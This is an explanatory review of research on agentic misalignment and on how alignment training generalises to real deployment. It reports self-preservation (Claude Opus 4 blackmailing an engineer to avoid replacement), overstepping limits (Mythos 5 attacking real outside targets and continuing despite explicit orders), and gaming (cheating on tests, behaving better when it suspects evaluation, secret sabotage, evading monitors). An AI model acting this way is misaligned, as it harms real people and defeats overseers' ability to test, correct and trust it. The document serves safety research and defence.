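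Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of trials even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

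The testers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment: an agent takes a harmful action to preserve itself or protect its goals. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

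1. Alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities.
3. Alignment training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs.

They think the third is largely responsible. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model had partly detached from the character that alignment training had shaped. They also trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or sabotage.

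Further alignment training did not make the problem worse, although the first explanation predicts that it would. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

The case against the second explanation is weaker. The reinforcement learning in these experiments concentrated on harmlessness, so it did not directly test whether training on coding or mathematics causes the problem. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a different model trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. During that training, the model's scores improved on every conversational alignment test except the one about blackmail.

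### Unused tools and longer system prompts

If gaps in coverage caused the misbehaviour, filling them should help. Kutasov and colleagues started with harmlessness tasks that covered many topics but mostly had the same form, in which a user made a harmful request or tried to get round the model's safeguards, and the system prompt was short or missing. They added tool definitions and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Some of the new prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping would be acceptable. The user's message stayed the same, the tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always in the conversation.

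*Teaching Claude Why* then trained a model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of the original and altered tasks. The model's scores on the agentic tests improved faster than with the original tasks alone. The paper's introduction describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant".

Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, nobody can tell which helped. Two more training runs, one changing only the tools and one changing only the system prompts, could separate the effects.

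Tools the model never needed may have made a difference, which is odd. One possible explanation is that harmful requests in training almost always came without tools, while tools appeared mainly in harmless coding work. The model could then have learned to check for harm only when it had no tools. Adding unused tools to harmful requests would weaken the link between harm and the absence of tools. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

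### Dilemmas for the model and dilemmas for the user

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on situations like those in the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and collected responses in which it declined. In one version, they generated the responses under an extra system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, then removed that prompt before training. In those responses, the model was more likely to explain its values as well as decline.

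A third dataset changed who faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude then rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

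The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, responses that decline | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, responses with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
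| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, prompts not rewritten | Not stated | 2% |
| Advice to users, responses not rewritten | Not stated | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on the advice data also did better overall on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour.

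The last row suggests that changing who faces the dilemma achieved little by itself. Without the final rewriting of the responses, the advice data left misalignment at 19%, close to where it started. Training on the test-like dilemmas also had little effect when the responses merely declined. In both cases, the quality of the response mattered more than the choice of scenario.

Training on test-like scenarios also makes the test less informative. According to Anthropic, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 to the time of writing had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave in unfamiliar ones. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the test-like scenarios, although the two models also differ in many other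 ways.

### Why reasons may carry further than actions

Suppose a training example shows a model refusing to blackmail an engineer over his affair. Many rules would produce that response, such as "never mention affairs", "never threaten engineers" and "never coerce people". A developer could rule out the first two by varying the secret and the victim. Alternatively, the response could explain that it is wrong to coerce someone with private information, which fits only the last of the three rules.

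An explanation can thus partly replace varied examples, because it identifies which features of the situation matter. It may also help in situations no developer has listed, such as threatening to expose a colleague's debts. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues fit this account but do not isolate the effect of explanations, since the rewritten responses may also have been better in other ways.

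Another of their methods puts the reasons in documents instead of responses. They trained models on articles about Claude's constitution and stories that described an AI's decisions and motives. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The advantage persisted when they later trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

### Model spec midtraining

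In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a more controlled way. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, they trained a model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the behaviour.

The researchers' simplest experiment used a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, that could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things. They wrote one spec for each explanation and midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American political positions.

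The cheese demonstrations fitted both explanations, so they could not determine what the model should prefer on other subjects. The documents supplied that information. Midtraining alone had a weaker effect than midtraining combined with training on the cheese examples.

Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment. Their demonstrations were short conversations with a single reply. In the tests, the model worked on a long task as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. The table shows average misalignment rates for two Qwen models.

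| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Good behaviour carried over to a setting that differed in length, tools and autonomy. The subject was less new, because the researchers had written the spec to address self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement. The result therefore doesn't show that a general document would have prepared the model for a kind of temptation its writers had not considered.

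Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Without it, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 10 times as many if the demonstrations included written reasoning, and about 60 times as many if they didn't. At the largest scale, 80,000 demonstrations with written reasoning brought Qwen3's misalignment rate close to zero even without midtraining, so the advantage may disappear when developers have plenty of data.

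The researchers also directly compared explaining rules with widening their coverage. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many more specific rules. The second and third were equally long, and both led to less misalignment than the first.

Explanations reduced how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action, and did so more than extra rules did. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the basic rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

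### When later training points the other way

An independent test found that the effect is easy to undo. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, with rules such as favouring qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Another set described AIs that pick the cheapest crew.

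Copies of the language model GLM-4.5-Air were midtrained on 190 million tokens from either the charter set or the profit set, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This result agrees with the cheese experiment.

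The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew only 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

In CoinRun, the game used to study goal misgeneralization, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to teach the right goal, whereas here 2% of examples taught the wrong one. In both cases, a few examples that distinguished between two goals outweighed many that were consistent with both. Developers therefore need to check their other training data for even rare cases that reward the wrong motive.

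Midtraining was also a weak substitute for demonstrating every rule. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that used five of the charter's rules and left out two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the omitted rules 53% of the time with charter midtraining and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller when they also removed worked examples of those two rules from the midtraining documents and kept only descriptions. In a second experiment, which used an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made models less likely to follow the others.

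OpenAI also found little carry-over. It midtrained models similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behaved well or badly, taken from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), then trained them to reason. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the good examples helped and the bad ones hurt, as in the earlier study. On agentic tests, neither group of models differed clearly from a model that had skipped the documents. In conversation, both groups did at least as well as that model, and the bad examples were usually about as useful as the good ones.

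These documents were stories about AI behaviour, not explanations of a spec. OpenAI also left out safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found lasting effects when they followed their documents with reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later alignment training, in which case they would have little effect without that training.

### What other developers vary

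*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI that varies both the subject of a conversation and the trait it tests. The researchers built realistic conversations about health, education, law, engineering and other subjects, each testing a trait such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for human welfare, often under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of compute.

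The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). When the researchers excluded health and science from the new data, the model still improved on health tests graded against criteria written by doctors. When they used only health conversations, it improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. This is good evidence that the new data need not cover every topic, although the ordinary training data in the mixture may have covered some of the missing subjects.

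Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-reply conversations similar to Anthropic's advice data, then chose four tests that differed from this training data in known ways. Two tests required the model to use tools, one under pressure to perform and the other under a threat to its autonomy. The other two were longer conversations, one with a simulated client who has delusions and one with an AI that adapts its pressure over five turns. Training on the single-reply conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, and midtraining helped on most of them.

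Because the new conversations contained no tool calls, the model also sometimes became worse at using tools. On one of the safety tests, a failure to use tools could look like a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent such losses, so developers may need to preserve some factors in the data even when they are unrelated to the behaviour they want to teach.

Developers also vary tools to make agents more capable. *DIVE* (2026) describes a method that generates tasks for many different sets of tools. The agent is first trained on successful demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning on tasks it solves only some of the time.

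### Safe behaviour may need denser coverage

Training tasks varied enough to teach a model a skill may not be varied enough to teach it to use that skill safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) compares agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who ignored safety. The tests included a simulated drone and a language model that handled customer records. Both groups imitated their teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

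Their theory uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how quickly the right behaviour can change as the task changes. If *f*(*Q*) is the best way to control a system for task *Q*, the constant is the largest possible value of

‖*f*(*Q*₁) − *f*(*Q*₂)‖ / ‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖.

They prove that, in some simple control problems, this constant can be far larger when the controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbances. Two similar tasks may then need quite different safe behaviour.

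Suppose an agent facing a new task copies its behaviour from the nearest training task. If the constant is three times as large, the training tasks must be three times as close together to guarantee the same accuracy. With five factors, that requires about 3⁵, or 243, times as many tasks. This is a worst-case calculation, and a model that has learned a good general principle could need far fewer.

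*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of controlling the diversity of fine-tuning data. Performance rose with the diversity of the instructions but was more closely related to the diversity of words in the responses. More variety also takes more training. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of small artificial datasets, the most diverse data gave the best results only with enough training, and moderate diversity worked better when training was short.

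### Limits of the evidence

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones. They can't fully explain why documents teach the constitution better than chat does. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

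Baines and colleagues used only a few model families and usually trained one model per condition. They copied public midtraining methods and expect large developers to have better ones. OpenAI tested only one kind of document and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

All these tests cover failures that someone thought to look for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures and found that recent models from several developers still misbehaved in newly written scenarios. For example, models secretly sabotaged an experiment and helped a company founder hide a payment to himself.

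## Deployment conditions that alignment training cannot reproduce

Developers can vary the tools, prompts and topics in alignment training by writing new examples, but they can't create an example in which a bad answer hurts a real person without letting that person get hurt. If they describe a victim instead, they change only the text of the example, and a bad answer still harms no one.

Let *x* stand for everything a model receives, such as instructions, files and the results of its tool calls. Let *r* be 1 if its actions have real effects and 0 if they don't. The model chooses its actions based on *x* alone. If real and simulated situations produce the same *x*, the model behaves the same way in both, and simulated training is as good as real training. If *x* contains hints about *r*, training covers only the kinds of *x* that go with *r* = 0, and *r* is a factor that training doesn't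 vary.

Small hints that a model is in a simulation add up over a long job. Suppose a model starts with even odds that its surroundings are simulated, and each tool result is 1.1 times as likely in a simulation as in reality. After 50 independent results, the odds are about 117 to 1 in favor of a simulation.

### What developers can only stage

Training lacks real stakes because a grader scores the model's actions and they affect nobody else. Developers can train on records of real jobs, but the model's new answer still goes to a grader instead of the customer. Yet whether an action is acceptable often depends on whether its target is real. A cybersecurity exercise may require the model to attack a practice server, but the same attack on a stranger's server would be a crime. If every server in training is a practice server, the model is never penalized for ignoring the difference.

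Whether a model is being tested should be a nuisance factor, since the right action is the same either way. Training can't vary this factor because every training example is a kind of test. Developers could add "this is real" to some examples, but that would be false, and a model that often saw the phrase in staged scenarios might learn to treat it as a sign of a test. Telling a model that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. Anthropic describes tests in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

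Training also can't reproduce choices that depend on capabilities a model does not yet have. A weak model can say what it would do with greater skill, but it can't practise making the choice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports signs of this problem. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with an assigned target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

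| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
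| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met an obstacle, so its score is weak evidence of how a more skilled model with the same tendencies would behave. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its work before the exercise ended. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, so greater capability does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

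A real chance to cause large harm is the hardest condition to include in training. Developers let a model they don't yet trust act only where they can tolerate its mistakes, so it learns entirely from safe situations. Once they trust it with a power grid or a company's accounts, a single mistake may be permanent. Good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous situations on the first attempt, because developers can't let a catastrophe happen in order to train on it. The transfer guarantee for domain randomization described earlier also does not cover settings where mistakes are permanent.

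This argument is strongest if the model can tell a genuine opportunity from a staged one. If it can't, it has in effect already practised the dangerous case in staged form. But capable models do check whether a situation is real. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, the code-hosting site. At one point it concluded that the site was real, and at another that the whole site was fabricated. Developers can also extend a model's powers gradually, which makes each shift smaller, but the possible harm still grows with each step.

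### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show that its models often recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it was being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Mythos 5 reports that the model had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. Evaluators who look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

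For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

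In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), tested Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may also have reminded the model that its conduct mattered. Fable 5.2 still cheated in a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, so part of its good record may come from recognising traps.

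If a model can recognise tests, they could greatly understate how often it misbehaves in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If it mistakes only 1% of real use for a test, its rate in deployment is about 19.8%. More training on recognisable tests might lower the 1% rate without changing the 20% rate.

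A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The test may overstate the danger if the model attacks someone because it thinks the person and setting are simulated, and understate it if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated exercises, but identified one in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models suspected such a test far more often and attacked far less. The researchers can't tell whether those models were better aligned or better at spotting the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this question.

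GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that a language model did simulate everything. The attacks were still outside the assigned task, and models sometimes make this claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing is real.

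Better simulations would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A newer model might notice differences that those models missed, so developers would have to repeat the check with each release. Anthropic took the main case studies in one audit from runs where the model did not mention a test. This is a weaker safeguard because a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Mythos 5 shows.

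### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, October 2026). For the report, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed one of those runs from just before a harmful step to see whether better information about the target would have stopped the model.

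On long jobs, the software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, first correcting wording that described real people as simulated, then adding up to 16 clarifications. Some were evidence, such as the fact that an account was much older than the exercise. Others were direct statements that the target was outside the authorised scope, or that an attack would have consequences for real people. The model then resumed its job for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the tool results, so the model's actions affected no one.

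The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and asked the model about the target in separate runs. From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

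Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed little or no gap when asked only whether the target was real. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment.

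Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for its belief that the target was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the target was real, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often as its attack went on. Yet when another model reviewed the tool results from 25 runs, it judged that they were evidence against any link between the target and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the details of that training.

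The replay is good evidence that information about real victims did not control what the model did, even when the model could use that information to answer questions. One would expect this if whether the target was real had never affected the reward in the model's cybersecurity training, although nobody has tested that explanation. The replay is not evidence that real stakes make no difference, because only what the model read about the target varied, and the target itself was simulated in every run. The original attack took place on the real internet, however, so for this one run at least, the model behaved similarly in simulation and in reality.

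The design also limits the result in two ways. The replay began with an attack already under way, so it tested only whether the model would stop, which leaves open whether it would start one. The test could not detect a small effect either, because the model attacked in all 25 runs, and the true rate could still be as low as about 89%.

### Herd's proposal to broaden the training set

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd argues for covering more of these situations in training. He compares ethical judgement to recognising forks. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two, even if the lighting and angle are familiar. A wooden two-tined fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from its training. Herd considers this second case roughly comparable to training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running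 the world.

He would broaden training by adding kinds of decision far beyond present use. In one of his examples, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model concludes from a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its system prompt. In a third, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in ways almost everyone would prefer. He would also vary the contexts of these decisions, including their details, their length and how much room the model has to reason. A program would generate the scenarios, which should probably be adversarial.

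Herd favors explicit training on high-stakes decisions mainly because he expects it to be more reliable than hoping that "be helpful and harmless while doing small tasks" extends to them. The training would also settle edge cases that developers might otherwise overlook, such as a model noticing that humans are a small fraction of the beings whose welfare could matter. Including a small share of such examples would add little burden, and he thinks the better generalization might also improve capabilities. He cites the drone that learned to fly in randomized hallways as a precedent. He does not expect the method to solve alignment alone, and says it does not directly address the possibility that a model develops internal goals.

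Herd himself worries that the training could amount to a lie. In an extreme case, developers might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason well, then add a final stage that teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects a strong reasoner to notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but it does combine several aims, such as following instructions, keeping users engaged and solving hard problems. If the rest of the training gives no strong reason to adopt another goal, Herd thinks the added examples could legitimately settle what the system's goals are. He says nobody knows what it would mean for such a messy system to have a "true goal".

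The replay suggests a further difficulty with Herd's examples, which end by asking the model what it would do. Mythos 5 could answer such questions correctly while doing the opposite. Training would probably have to place these dilemmas inside long jobs, where the model has to act and could gain by acting badly. Herd's call for varied contexts allows for this, but a model that recognized that an opportunity to escape was staged might learn only how to behave in tests.

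### Principles, or limits on what a model can do

Anthropic relies partly on a principle in its constitution for Claude. As quoted by cheema, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this rule would not need training with real stakes, because it would not have to work out whether the stakes were real. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that explained values generalize further than bare refusals, which gives this approach some support.

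The rule also makes sense under uncertainty. Suppose harming a real person is 100 times as bad as finishing a task is good. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below 1%, and a stray file in a code repository could hardly justify that much confidence. But a model that reasons towards the convenient answer can conclude that the chance is zero. Fable 5.2's different cheating rates suggest that Anthropic has not yet trained the rule in reliably. Herd sees principles and broader data as compatible, because he expects any method, including training on a constitution, to work better with a wider range of examples.

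UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise describe alignment as only one safeguard. They call for monitoring by other language models and for secure sandboxes, which keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. If a sandbox works, developers don't need to know how the model would treat a real victim, because the model can't reach one.

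In ordinary use, though, a model often needs real access to be useful, so limits can reduce potential harm but not eliminate it. Limits can also fail, as Anthropic's accidental internet connection shows. Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the harmful action look acceptable.
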